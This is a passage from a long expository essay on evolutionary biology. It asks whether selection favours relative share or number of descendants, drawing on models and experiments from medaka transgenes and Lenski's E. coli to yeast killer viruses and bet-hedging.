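The best-known example in fish is mostly a prediction. In *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*, Muir and Howard (1999) asked what would happen if a few genetically modified fish escaped into a wild population. They worked with Japanese medaka, a small fish, some of which carried an added growth-hormone gene. Using equations, they predicted that the gene would spread because it helped males win mates, and that the population would then go extinct because the carriers' young survived poorly. They called this the Trojan gene hypothesis.

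Only part of the computer model's input came from measurements of modified fish. According to Purdue News' *Transgenic fish could threaten wild populations* (2000), the researchers found that 30% fewer modified young than ordinary young survived to three days of age. They took the fourfold mating advantage from observations of large, ordinary male medaka. The extinction, which Muir said could come within 40 generations, happened only in the model.

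Rough arithmetic shows why the model behaves like the example with allele A. While the gene is rare, about half its copies are in females, which have 0.7 times the normal survival and no mating advantage. The other half are in males, which survive equally badly but get four times as many matings, so their relative success is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. The average of 0.7 and 2.8 is 1.75, so the gene spreads quickly. Once every male carries it, none has a mating advantage, but survival is still 0.7 times normal. If nothing made up for the loss, a population of 10,000 fish would fall to about one in 26 or so generations.

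Better survival among the remaining young might well make up for the early deaths, however. In one later experiment, ordinary female medaka laid an average of 187 eggs in ten days. Most of the young must die in any stable population, so losing 30% in the first three days might simply leave more food for the rest. Muir himself warned that the model assumed a constant environment, and that changes in the rest of the fish's genes could cancel the effect.

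Later evidence on the mating advantage is mixed. In *Transgenic male mating advantage provides opportunity for Trojan gene effect*, Howard, DeWoody and Muir (2004) tested modified males directly and reported that they had an overwhelming advantage, but that their offspring survived less well. In the egg-counting study, *Full life-cycle assessment of gene flow consistent with fitness differences in transgenic*, Pennington, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2010) found that ordinary males had the advantage. When an ordinary male and a male from the team's first modified line competed for a female, the ordinary male alone fertilised the eggs in 53% of matings, the modified male alone in 27%, and both males in the rest.

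Pennington and colleagues also released modified fish into large tanks of ordinary ones and let them breed freely. In a six-month trial, the modified fish disappeared from three of six tanks, declined in one and became more common in two. In a 19-month trial, they disappeared from five of six tanks, and one modified fish remained in the sixth. The populations shrank, but so did those in tanks with no modified fish, and tests pointed to a bacterial infection. The two kinds of fish also came from different strains, so the added gene may not explain all the differences between them.

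Whether the gene spreads also depends on the mating system. Common carp spawn in groups, and paternity tests of 1,138 young in *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* showed that small males fathered offspring alongside large ones. If large males have no mating advantage, the Trojan gene would not be expected to spread. Muir and Howard's reasoning holds if both their assumptions are true, but nobody in these studies saw a modified gene take over a population and destroy it.

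Designing a gene for the purpose is a more reliable way to produce that outcome. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that gets into more than the usual half of its carrier's offspring, so it can spread even if its carriers have fewer young. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* describes a mosquito gene drive. This drive also skews births towards males, so the population runs short of females. In simulated populations of 600, with carriers released at 10%, the drive reached a share of 100% and the population collapsed within 30 generations in 93% of 10,000 runs. The collapse left no copies of the drive. This too is a prediction, and it depends on fertility. In a simpler version of the model, the drive died out if male carriers had less than half the normal fertility.

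### When selection makes a population larger

Selection can also make a population larger. In Lively's model, the type that tolerated crowding better took over and raised the population from 10,000 to 12,500. Biologists call this K-selection, after K, the symbol for the density at which a population stops growing. The ecologist Robert MacArthur developed the idea in the 1960s.

Many textbooks call $K$ the environment's carrying capacity, as if it were the number of tiles that fit into a frame. Mallet, in *The struggle for existence*, thinks that this picture has confused ecologists for decades, and goes back to an older way of writing the growth rate per individual:

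$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = r - \alpha N$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate in an empty habitat and $\alpha$ is how much each extra individual slows growth. The population stops growing at $N = r/\alpha$. Both $r$ and $\alpha$ depend partly on the organisms, so the population size at which growth stops can evolve. Raymond Pearl, who popularised the version with $K$, used this kind of curve to predict that the US population would level off at 197 million, but it has since grown far beyond that.

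The older equation also makes it easy to see which mutants will succeed. Suppose that the population has settled at $r/\alpha$ and a mutant appears with its own values, $r'$ and $\alpha'$. While it is rare, it grows at the rate

$$r' - \alpha'\frac{r}{\alpha}$$

This is positive exactly when $r'/\alpha'$ is larger than $r/\alpha$. A mutant therefore spreads only if it could maintain a larger population than the existing type, so selection increases the total number of individuals with each takeover.

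This is the strongest result in favour of the descendants view, but it relies on an equation in which every individual adds equally to the crowding that everyone feels, so a type can't win by being especially bad for its rivals. MacArthur's account also allowed a type to win by suppressing its competitors. Bertram and Masel illustrate this with two types that reach the same density when living alone. The first suffers 0.9 times as much from a rival as from one of its own kind, while the second suffers 1.2 times as much. With these numbers, the first type takes over, and the total population dips by about 2% midway before returning to its original level.

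### A lottery for territories

Bertram and Masel's lottery model of competition for territories helps to distinguish these cases. A type can win through high fecundity, low adult mortality or competitive ability, but only some of these change the size of the population. The share equation stays accurate when strong selection acts on just one of them, though the reason differs for each trait.

If there are $T$ territories and $N$ adults, and each adult scatters $b$ young on average, a territory receives $bN/T$ of them on average, and the chance that it receives none is $e^{-bN/T}$. The number of new adults in each round is therefore

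$$(T - N)\left(1 - e^{-bN/T}\right)$$

which is the number of empty territories multiplied by the chance that at least one young organism lands on each.

Competitive ability doesn't appear in this formula, because it affects who wins a territory but not whether the territory is filled. In one of Bertram and Masel's examples, adults have five young each, one adult in eleven dies each round, and one type is five times as competitive as the other. About 91% of territories are full both before and after the stronger type takes over. In such cases a modeller can ignore population size, as the share equation does.

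Mortality changes the number of adults, but the share equation still holds. Suppose that two-thirds of one type's adults and five-sixths of the other's survive each round. The second type's survival rate is 1.25 times the first's whether the habitat is empty or full, so its relative advantage stays the same as the population grows.

Surprisingly, the strength of selection for higher fecundity hardly depends on population density, because two effects nearly cancel. As a more fertile type fills the habitat, fewer territories are left empty, so extra young contribute less to its spread. But those young also reach territories that would otherwise have stayed empty. If a third of adults die each round and average fecundity rises from 1 to 1.5, the proportion of territories in use rises from about 39% to 52%, yet the strength of selection barely changes.

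The cancellation is special to this kind of contest. In a simpler model that Bertram and Masel use for comparison, a type that suffers half as many deaths from crowding doubles the population as it takes over, and its own advantage doubles too. A modeller who assumed a constant relative fitness would get the speed of the takeover badly wrong.

The share equation fails in the lottery model for a similar reason when strong selection acts on two traits at once. Suppose a new type has 25% more young and loses fewer adults, so that the population needs 0.4 new adults per existing adult each round to replace its dead, down from 0.5. As this type spreads, fewer territories fall vacant, so its extra young become less valuable.

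None of this shows that selection favours share over number of descendants when the equation works. Better survival and higher fecundity raise the population, so the winner would be the same whether we counted descendants or measured share. The same is true of competitive ability when the total stays fixed. Bertram and Masel suggest that sexual selection may be this kind of fixed-total competition, which would fit Lorec's picture of rivals who gain only at one another's expense.

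A competitive trait that reduces the number of young can still shrink the population. Suppose that adults have two young each, a third of adults die each round, and a mutant is twice as competitive but has 10% fewer young. Under the model's equations, the mutant takes over, and the proportion of territories in use falls from about 58% to 56%. Meanwhile, the mutant's copies increase from one to more than half the number of territories, so it has far more descendants even though the population is slightly smaller.

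## Which competitors make up the baseline

In Bertram and Masel's lottery model, young organisms scatter at random over the whole habitat, so each one competes with all the others. Most real organisms compete mainly with their neighbours. An oak seedling competes for light with the trees around it, not with the oaks in the next valley. A biologist who thinks that selection favours relative fitness therefore has to work out which organisms belong in the baseline population. A trait that succeeds when competition is local may fail when each organism competes with all the others.

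### Soft and hard selection

Suppose two ponds each hold 100 asexual cells that share the pond's food. Prudent cells use the food slowly and efficiently, while greedy cells take it quickly and waste much of it. In either pond, a greedy cell leaves twice as many young as a prudent one, but both types leave fewer young when more of the cells are greedy. In the first pond, where 80 cells are prudent, a prudent cell leaves 10 young and a greedy cell leaves 20. In the second, where only 20 are prudent, a prudent cell leaves 2 and a greedy cell leaves 4.

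| | Prudent cells, first pond | Prudent cells, second pond | Prudent share of both ponds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Among all the young | 800 of 1,200 | 40 of 360 | 53.8% |
| If each pond contributes 100 young | about 67 of 100 | about 11 of 100 | 38.9% |

The prudent type loses share in both ponds, but its overall share depends on how many young each pond contributes to the next generation. Under hard selection, each locality contributes in proportion to what it produces. The first pond then supplies about three-quarters of the next generation, and the prudent type rises from 50% to 53.8% overall. Under soft selection, each locality contributes a fixed number, perhaps because a pond has room for only 100 cells. Most of the first pond's young then die, and the prudent type falls to 38.9%.

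Even under hard selection, the prudent type keeps winning only if prudent cells go on living mostly with other prudent cells. If the young mixed evenly before settling in new ponds, every pond would start with the same proportions and produce the same amount, and the prudent type's share would fall in every pond.

The pond example doesn't distinguish share from number of descendants. Under hard selection, the 100 prudent cells leave 840 young and the 100 greedy cells leave 720. Under soft selection, about 78 of the 200 survivors are prudent and 122 are greedy. In each case, the winner leads on both measures, provided that the biologist counts after crowding has taken effect. A biologist who counted the young earlier would pick the wrong winner under soft selection.

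Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, expresses this kind of conflict in a formula for an individual's fitness:

$$w = \frac{x}{y}(1 - y)$$

Here $x$ is the individual's competitiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the average in its group. The first factor is the individual's share of what the group produces. The second is the group's output, which falls as its members become more competitive.

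An individual with a higher $x$ gets a larger share, but it also tends to live in a group with a higher $y$, because members of a group resemble each other. Let $r$ be the average rise in $y$ for each unit rise in $x$. In this model $r$ is also the fraction of the variation in competitiveness that lies between groups, so it is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform. Selection stops pushing competitiveness up or down at the level $z$ where the gain in share balances the loss in output:

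$$\frac{1-r}{z} - \frac{r}{1-z} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = 1 - r$$

In the ponds, 36% of the variation lies between groups. If this were always the case, selection in this model would favour a competitiveness of 0.64.

Soft selection removes the second factor because each group contributes the same amount whatever its members do. Only the term $(1-r)/z$ remains, and it is positive whenever $r$ is below 1. Frank points out that competitiveness then tends to increase however closely related the group's members are.

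### When harming a rival pays

If selection rewards share, an organism might gain by making its rivals do worse. Biologists use the word spite for behaviour that harms both the individual that does it and the individual on the receiving end. Imagine $N$ individuals who would each leave one offspring. One of them gives up $c$ offspring in order to cost a single rival $h$. It now has $1-c$ of the group's $N-c-h$ offspring, and this is more than its original share of $1/N$ when

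$$h > (N-1)c$$

With $c = 0.1$ in a group of five, $h$ must be above 0.4. In a group of 1,000 it would have to be above 99.9, which is impossible because the rival has only one offspring to lose. With this value of $c$, selection can't favour harming one rival in any group larger than ten.

Suppose the harm in the group of five is 0.8. The spiteful individual has 0.9 offspring instead of 1, but the group's total falls from 5 to 4.1, so the individual's share rises from 20% to about 22%. Selection appears at first to have favoured share at the expense of number.

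But that depends on who fills the space the rival's offspring would have taken. If the site always supports five adults, more of the remaining young survive to fill it, and the spiteful individual ends up with about 1.1 surviving offspring. It has gained both descendants and a larger share of the population. If the young instead leave to compete with those from a thousand other sites, the loss of one rival hardly helps, and the individual still has about 10% fewer offspring than average. The act therefore succeeds under soft selection and fails under hard selection, and the final count of descendants gives the right answer in both cases.

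Even under soft selection, the three bystanders do better than the spiteful individual because they benefit from the extra room without giving up anything to create it. The spiteful type gains share only because the victim's loss lowers the average of the other four.

### Relatedness is also relative

Hamilton's rule leads to the same condition, if the biologist measures relatedness against the right population. Alan Grafen described relatedness in 1985 as a comparison of this kind. Let $\overline{p}$ be an allele's share of the reference population, $p_A$ its frequency in the individual that acts and $p_R$ its average frequency in the individuals affected. Then

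$$r = \frac{p_R - \overline{p}}{p_A - \overline{p}}$$

Recipients who carry the allele less often than the average member of the population have negative relatedness.

If the spiteful individual is the only carrier in its group, then $p_A$ is 1, $\overline{p}$ is $1/N$ and the victim's frequency is 0. The victim's relatedness is therefore $-1/(N-1)$, or $-1/4$ in a group of five. In Hamilton's rule, the harm is a negative benefit, so multiplying it by this negative relatedness gives a gain of $h/(N-1)$. Selection favours the act when this gain exceeds $c$, which is the condition above. In a population of millions, the victim's relatedness would be almost zero, so the harm would bring almost no gain.

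A change of baseline can also reduce high relatedness to about zero. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 10% in a species, but young settle near home, so a carrier's neighbours have it 55% of the time. Measured against the species, the neighbours' relatedness to the carrier is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or one half, the same as for full siblings. If the neighbours compete only with each other, the baseline is the neighbourhood, where the allele's frequency is about 55%, so their relatedness is about zero.

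This definition applies to one allele at a time. In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2019) contrast it with pedigree relatedness, which comes from shared ancestry and applies to the whole genome. An allele that made its carriers recognise and help each other would benefit if relatedness were measured at that allele, even if the carriers had few other genes in common. The help would be a disadvantage to the other genes, and Fromhage and Jennions expect selection on those genes to suppress the allele eventually.

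Peter Taylor showed in 1992 how local competition can cancel the benefit of helping relatives. In a simple asexual version of his model, each site has room for a fixed number of adults, who breed once and die. Some of the young stay and the rest scatter to other sites. An adult that helps has $c$ fewer young, and a neighbour has $b$ more. If $F$ is the relatedness between neighbours, measured against the whole population, Hamilton's rule seems to favour helping when $Fb > c$.

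However, the extra $b - c$ young can find places only by displacing others. Some of those others are strangers at distant sites, and some are the helper's own relatives at home. On average their relatedness to the helper is also $F$, so the full effect of helping is

$$-c + Fb - F(b-c) = -c(1-F)$$

The benefit has disappeared, leaving only a loss. Keeping more of the young at home doesn't help. It makes neighbours more closely related, but it also means that more of the displaced young are relatives, and these two effects cancel exactly. They would no longer cancel exactly if a cooperative site could support more adults or send out extra young without displacing others.

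Parents can avoid some of this competition by sending their young away. In Frank's model, selection favours sending away a fraction $(r-d)/(r-d^2)$ of the young, where $r$ is the relatedness between neighbours and $d$ is the fraction of travellers that die on the way. If $r$ is one half and $d$ is one fifth, a parent should send away about 65% of its young. The survivors compete mostly with strangers, and relatives at home have more room.

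### Experiments with *Pseudomonas*

Researchers have tested these ideas with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which needs iron but often finds it only in insoluble form. Cells release molecules called siderophores, which bind the iron so that cells can absorb it. Niehus and colleagues (2017) explain that cells can use siderophores made by other cells of the same strain. Making siderophores can use up resources a cell needs to grow, so a mutant that makes none may outcompete its neighbours by using theirs.

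In *Cooperation and competition in pathogenic bacteria* (2004), Griffin, West and Buckling let populations of *P. aeruginosa* evolve in the laboratory. They varied how closely related the cells in each group were and whether competition was mainly within groups or across the whole population. Higher relatedness led to more siderophore production, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but more local competition led to less. Relatedness also made less difference when competition was more local, which fits both Taylor's cancellation and the formula for soft selection. Because the experimenters controlled both conditions, the results are good evidence about cause and effect, but they don't show how local the competition is in an infected lung or in soil.

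In a later experiment, Kuemmerli and colleagues (2010) created hard selection on agar plates. A colony's chance of going on to the next generation depended on how productive its plate was compared with the others and how common its type was on that plate, which correspond to the two factors in Frank's formula. In another treatment, they gave cooperators and cheats on a mixed plate the same chance of going on, so cheats gained nothing within the plate and only the differences between plates counted. Their earlier experiments had shown that dispersing colonies across the whole population generally leaves neighbours too distantly related to satisfy Hamilton's rule. As with the ponds, competition between groups helps cooperators only if they mostly live together.

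Local competition has the opposite effect on spite. Some *P. aeruginosa* cells burst and release toxins that kill other strains but spare their own. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, by Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, reports that selection favoured spiteful strains more when competition was local. A dead victim leaves food and space for nearby cells, so the spiteful strain must be common enough locally to take most of them. But if it is too common, it has few victims left. Inglis and colleagues therefore link spite to intermediate local frequencies.

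"Local competition" can cause confusion, because organisms may compete over different things at different distances. In the siderophore experiments, competition was local when a productive group gained little or nothing over other groups. In another of Frank's models, a productive group always gains, and competition is local when individuals take resources from neighbours rather than strangers. With $r$ at one half, selection favours a competitiveness of 0.5 if individuals take from neighbours and about 0.67 if they take from strangers. Local competition makes organisms more restrained in this model because they would be taking resources from their own kin.

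### Measuring bacteria against their ancestor

These bacteria, like the *Myxococcus* cheaters, reproduce asexually but still compete for a share of the population. A group of asexual cells has a baseline if its members compete for the same limited food or space.

The best-known example is a long-running experiment on *Escherichia coli* led by Richard Lenski. His team started twelve populations from a common ancestor. Every day they move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a small supply of glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, over roughly 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out.

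This routine keeps average growth at about a hundredfold a day however well the bacteria adapt, so an absolute count of offspring would show almost no improvement. Average relative fitness within the living population would show none either, because it is always 1. To measure progress, the team needs a competitor that isn't evolving. They regularly freeze samples and can revive the ancestor to compete with its descendants.

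A harmless genetic marker makes one competitor's colonies red and the other's white, so researchers can count each type before and after the contest. They define fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved bacteria multiply 180-fold in a day and the ancestor 20-fold, their growth rates are $\ln 180 = 5.19$ and $\ln 20 = 3.00$ per day, so the evolved type's fitness is 1.73.

That is close to the value for the evolved populations after 60,000 generations, according to a curve the team fitted to data from the first 50,000. The curve gives 1.66 at 40,000 generations and 1.72 at 60,000. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 new competitions run to check the curve. The team used a bacterium from generation 40,000 as the opponent, because a closer match allowed longer and more precise contests.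 Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, nine populations gained an average of 5.1% in fitness. The curve had predicted 3.9%, and a rival curve with an upper limit to fitness had predicted 1.3%.

Changing opponents is safe only if fitness is transitive, meaning that B's score against A multiplied by C's score against B gives C's score against A. de Visser and Lenski (2002), in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI*, tested this in one of the twelve populations. They took 21 samples spanning 20,000 generations and ran each one three times against each of five opponents from different times. The choice of opponent did not detectably change how the samples compared.

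In the preprint *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested strains carrying one or two of five mutations that commonly spread early in Lenski's experiment. In about 80% of the pairs of strains, the size of one strain's advantage depended on how common that strain was. Usually the advantage shrank as the strain spread, and some sets of three strains clearly broke the transitive pattern.

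Part of the explanation is that fast growers use up the glucose sooner. A mutant that grows 10% faster than the ancestor would gain about 58% on it in a day when the ancestor is in the majority, but about 52% when the mutant is, because the glucose runs out sooner. An effect of this size would barely show between strains thousands of generations apart, which probably explains why de Visser and Lenski didn't find it. The ancestor therefore seems to be a good baseline for measuring large, long-term gains, but a poor one for ranking close relatives.

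### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

In one yeast population, the ancestor was an unreliable baseline even over the long term. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied the population over 1,000 generations of asexual growth. A clone from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the original ancestor, and a clone from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than the one from generation 335. If these advantages added up, the generation-1,000 clone would have been about 5% fitter than the ancestor. Instead, it often lost to the ancestor, and won only if it started out common enough.

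The cause was a virus inside the ancestor's cells. The virus makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and it makes its host immune to that toxin. By generation 335 the yeast had lost the toxin but kept the immunity. By generation 1,000 it had lost the immunity too, which did no harm because no toxin remained in the population. When the researchers revived the ancestor, its toxin killed the latest clone's cells, and was more effective the more common the ancestor was. After the researchers removed the ancestor's virus, the latest clone was 4.3% fitter than the ancestor at any starting frequency.

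Buskirk and colleagues found no sign that making the toxin made the yeast less fit, so selection among yeast cells doesn't explain why they lost it. Competition among the hundred or so viruses in each cell does explain it. The researchers bred cells that contained both normal and altered viruses and repeatedly restarted each line from a single cell, which left little opportunity for selection between cells. Every line lost the ability to kill, and in most of them the altered virus took over. For a virus particle, the main baseline was the other particles in the same cell, and a variant could outcompete them even if it left the yeast defenceless against an earlier competitor.

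About half of 142 populations lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% lost immunity as well. It is much rarer for a descendant to lose to its direct ancestor. Buskirk and colleagues know of no other confirmed case, and they think a famous earlier report actually compared rival lineages living at the same time.

*Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021), a commentary on the study, concludes that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true when fitness is measured against the original ancestor. But each clone was fitter than the one before it, and the latest was fitter than an ancestor without the virus. The yeast cells had competed only with others alive at the time, so selection did nothing to preserve their ability to beat an opponent that had disappeared hundreds of generations earlier.

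### Longer time spans and other species

Competition also takes place between species, usually over much longer periods. Frank uses an example from the biologist George Williams, in which fossils show that horses became larger over time. Larger horses may have outcompeted smaller ones within each species. Alternatively, smaller horses may usually have won within species, while species of large horses lasted longer. Average size would increase in both cases.

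Species appear and die out far less often than individuals do. Frank allows for this by raising the group's factor in his formula to a power $s$, which stands for how often groups compete relative to individuals:

$$w = \frac{x}{y}(1-y)^s, \qquad z = \frac{1-r}{1-r+rs}$$

If half the variation lies between groups, and competition between groups is as frequent as competition within them, selection favours a competitiveness of 0.5. If competition between groups is a hundred times rarer, the favoured competitiveness rises to 0.99, and it returns to about 0.5 only if 99% of the variation lies between groups. In this rough model, differences in how long species last can rarely outweigh competition within them, unless members of each species are almost identical in the trait concerned.

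The same formula applies to viruses, which may compete for many generations inside one host before any of them reach another. Frank simulated a cycle of this kind. In the first round, average competitiveness rose by about 20% during competition within groups, then fell by about 40% when groups with less competitive members founded most of the new ones. A biologist who sampled only the first phase would conclude that selection favours competitiveness.

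An organism's success can depend on restraint in a species it doesn't compete with. In another of Frank's models, individuals compete only with their own species, but greed in either of two species damages a habitat that both use. Selection favours more restraint when restrained members of one species tend to live and disperse with restrained members of the other. If the two species disperse separately, these partnerships keep breaking up, which removes most of the extra selection for restraint.

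The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat doubts that selection acts in opposite directions at different levels. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* (2015), he notes that nobody calls a mouse fitter than an elephant because it has more young per generation, since the two species have generations of different lengths and live in different conditions. He thinks biologists make this kind of mistake when they say that selection favours asexual individuals but sexual species. Asexual individuals have more offspring over short periods in stable conditions, while sexual species last longer over periods in which conditions change. Bourrat argues that if biologists measured both over the same period and in the same environment, they would have no reason to think more than one process was at work.

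The two-pond example partly supports him. Within each pond, greedy cells leave more young than prudent ones, but across both ponds over the same year, the average prudent cell leaves 8.4 young and the average greedy cell 7.2. Comparing all the cells together explains the prudent type's success under hard selection, without a separate process acting on ponds. But measuring over the same period doesn't determine which young compete with each other. If each pond has room for only 100 cells and the young can't leave, the greedy type spreads despite having fewer young on average.

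## How chance separates average offspring from success

A type's average number of offspring is not always enough to tell whether it will spread, though the examples so far have assumed it is. A type can leave more offspring on average than its rival and still disappear if good and bad luck affect all its members at once.

Suppose members of a steady asexual type always leave 2 offspring. Members of a variable type all leave 1 in a bad year and 3.2 in a good one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and a generation lasts one year. The variable type averages (1 + 3.2)/2 = 2.1 offspring, so it has the higher absolute fitness. But one bad year and one good year multiply its numbers by 1 × 3.2 = 3.2, and the steady type's by 2 × 2 = 4.

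Growth over many generations depends on the geometric mean, which is the constant multiplier that would produce the same total growth. For the variable type it is $\sqrt{3.2}$, or about 1.79, compared with 2 for the steady type. With unlimited room, both types would keep growing, but the variable type's share would shrink towards zero. In a population of limited size, the variable type eventually dies out.

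The average of 2.1 is still correct, and after 100 generations it gives the variable type about 130 times as many expected descendants as the steady type. But most of those expected descendants come from a few extremely lucky histories. The variable type needs at least 60 good years out of 100 to be ahead, and the chance of that is about 3%.

The type with the higher absolute fitness usually loses, but this doesn't make the relative score a better guide, because expected relative fitness can be just as misleading. While the variable type is rare, the population averages 2 offspring, so the variable type's relative fitness is 0.5 in bad years and 1.6 in good ones. The average is 1.05, which suggests that the variable type should spread.

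| Variable type's share | Relative fitness, bad year | Relative fitness, good year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| One sixth | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| One half | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| Nine tenths | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.97 |

Growth multiplies even when the variable type is rare, so one bad year and one good year multiply its share by 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. Its share therefore doesn't settle at the one-sixth or so of the population that the last column might suggest. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, notes that the advantage of being rare doesn't preserve both types in a model like this one. The fluctuations eventually remove one type, more often the one with the lower geometric mean.

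The type with the higher geometric mean of absolute fitness is therefore likely to prevail here. This mean is based on the number of descendants over many generations instead of one. That fits the descendants view, but it doesn't refute the share view, because the type whose numbers typically grow faster also gains share.

### Why a common type gains less from good luck

The averages in the table change because a common type raises the population average that biologists compare it with. When a type is rare, doubling its offspring nearly doubles its relative fitness. If it makes up nine-tenths of the population and both types start with 2 offspring, doubling its number to 4 raises the population average to 3.8. Its relative fitness therefore rises only from 1 to about 1.05.

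An extra offspring also raises a type's relative fitness by less than losing one lowers it. If each type makes up half the population and both usually leave 2 offspring, one more raises a type's relative fitness by 0.2, to 1.2, while one fewer lowers it by 0.33, to 0.67. A type that alternates between 3 and 1 offspring therefore has an average relative fitness of about 0.93, even though it still averages 2 offspring. Frank traces this idea of diminishing returns to the geneticist John Gillespie in 1977. Orr returned to it in 2007, and Lorec's critic appealed to one of Orr's models that has the same property.

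### Shared luck and separate luck

The variable type loses only because its members all have good and bad years together. Suppose each member still has an even chance of leaving 1 or 3.2 offspring, but independently of the others. In a large population, about half of them do well every year, so the type reliably averages close to 2.1 offspring and outgrows the steady type by 5% a generation.

Frank covers both cases by using the correlation, $\rho$, between the luck of two members of a type. It is 1 if they always do well or badly together and 0 if their luck is independent. If average offspring numbers are close to one, the fluctuations are small and the two types' luck is unrelated, type 1 tends to gain share when

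$$\mu_1 - \rho_1 q_1\sigma_1^2 > \mu_2 - \rho_2 q_2\sigma_2^2$$

Here $\mu$ is a type's average number of offspring, $\sigma^2$ is the variance in an individual's number of offspring, and $q$ is the type's share of the population. If we divide all the offspring numbers in the example by 2, the steady type averages 1 with no variance, and the variable type averages 1.05 with a variance of about 0.30. When the two types are equally common, the variable type has the advantage only if $\rho$ is below about a third.

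Even when individuals' luck is independent, chance variation in how many offspring an individual leaves slightly reduces its expected share of a small population. Suppose nine individuals each leave exactly one offspring, and a tenth leaves none or two with equal probability. The tenth starts as 10% of the population. Its offspring make up either none of the next generation or 2 of 11, which is 18.2%, so its expected share is 9.1%. In a population of 1,000, the same variation would reduce its expected share only from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

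Gillespie described this effect in 1974 with a formula that defines fitness as the average number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size, $\mu - \sigma^2/n$. The variance here is 1, so it lowers fitness by 0.1 in a population of ten and by 0.001 in a population of 1,000.

As with spite, number of descendants and share of the population agree once crowding has taken effect. They seem to differ before then, because the tenth individual still expects one offspring. If the site has room for only ten adults, the two young it has with good luck yield about 1.82 survivors on average, so across good and bad luck it expects 0.91 survivors.

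### A dispute over Gillespie's formula

Some philosophers argue from the formula that fitness can't be a cause of evolution. If fitness depends on the population size $n$, they say, it depends on something that isn't a property of any organism in the population. They conclude that fitness is only a statistical summary of what happened, a position called statisticalism.

In *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* (forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*), Ramsey replies that Gillespie's formula concerns relative fitness, and that absolute fitness depends on neither variance nor population size. If someone adds one dime and one penny a day to a jar that contains mostly pennies, the dimes' share rises even though both coins increase at the same rate. In Ramsey's view, philosophers who treat Gillespie's penalty as part of an organism's fitness mistake this kind of arithmetic for a cause. Ramsey also cites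 Thomas Hansen's 2017 finding that the formula leaves out the variance of some of the population's members, but considers this easy to fix.

Ramsey is right that inferring numbers from shares requires an argument. If the population in the example can grow freely, the tenth individual has the same expected number of offspring as everyone else.

Ramsey's claim that variance doesn't matter at all is less convincing. Philosophers often compare a type that always leaves 2 offspring with one whose members all leave 1 or all leave 3 in a given generation, and conclude that variance slows growth. Ramsey calls this comparison unfair because shared luck multiplies over generations, and proposes a rival that leaves 1 or 4, which has a geometric mean of 2. The two types then grow equally fast, but only because Ramsey chose numbers with the same geometric mean. For a given arithmetic mean, more variation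 between generations still slows growth. By using the geometric mean, Ramsey also concedes that expected offspring number is the wrong measure of fitness when luck is shared.

Variance in offspring number affects a new mutant's chance of establishing itself, even when luck is independent and success isn't measured as a share of the population. Haldane's mutant, with its small advantage $s$, had about a $2s$ chance. Smith and colleagues generalise this to $2s/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in offspring number. With a 1% advantage, the probability is 2% if the variance is 1, but only 0.5% if it is 4. This calculation depends only on the mutant's own offspring numbers. Ramsey could answer that the expected number of descendants is the same in both cases, but that number leaves out much of what determines whether the mutant's line survives.

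### Bet-hedging

Many desert annuals leave some of their seeds dormant even in a good year. Biologists explain this apparent waste as bet-hedging, which lowers a type's average number of offspring but makes that number vary less from year to year.

Smith and colleagues model seeds that either germinate or stay dormant each year. One year in twenty brings a drought. A seed that germinates in an empty habitat leaves 2.25 new seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while a dormant seed has a 95% chance of surviving any year. If every seed germinates, the number of seeds multiplies by an average of about 2.14 a year, but the first drought wipes out the type, so its geometric mean is zero. If a fifth of the seeds stay dormant, the average falls to 1.90 and the geometric mean rises to about 1.77.

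Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, argues that it is a mistake to describe the parent plant as a cautious investor, because what matters is variation in the success of the whole genotype, and a genotype doesn't make decisions. In Grafen's example, each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. A mother can produce young that survive only in wet years, young that survive only in dry years, or some of each. The best policy for her genotype is to produce equal numbers of each.

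Suppose that each mother with a rival genotype tosses a coin and produces only one kind. About half of these mothers lose all their young each year. But in a very large population, half of the genotype's young still survive each year, the same share as if every mother had divided her effort equally. Selection therefore favours neither genotype, whereas it would favour the mothers who divide their effort if bet-hedging were a matter of caution by individuals.

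Grafen proposes that individuals act as if to maximise their expected relative number of offspring. One offspring in a population of ten is 10% of the total, whereas 1,000 offspring in a population of a million are 0.1%. An offspring born in a lean year is therefore worth more than one born in a year when the whole population breeds well.

This seems to conflict with the steady and variable types, where expected relative fitness gave the wrong answer. The difference is that Grafen measures it at equilibrium, against a population that has already adopted the best available strategy, and assumes that mutation can produce any mixture of the available behaviours. Suppose a genotype leaves $W$ offspring per member, a number that varies from year to year. A mutant genotype switches a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its members to a behaviour that leaves $V$. The geometric mean is highest when the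 average logarithm of offspring number is highest, and the switch changes that average by

$$E[\ln(W + \varepsilon(V - W))] - E[\ln W] \approx \varepsilon\left(E\left[\frac{V}{W}\right] - 1\right)$$

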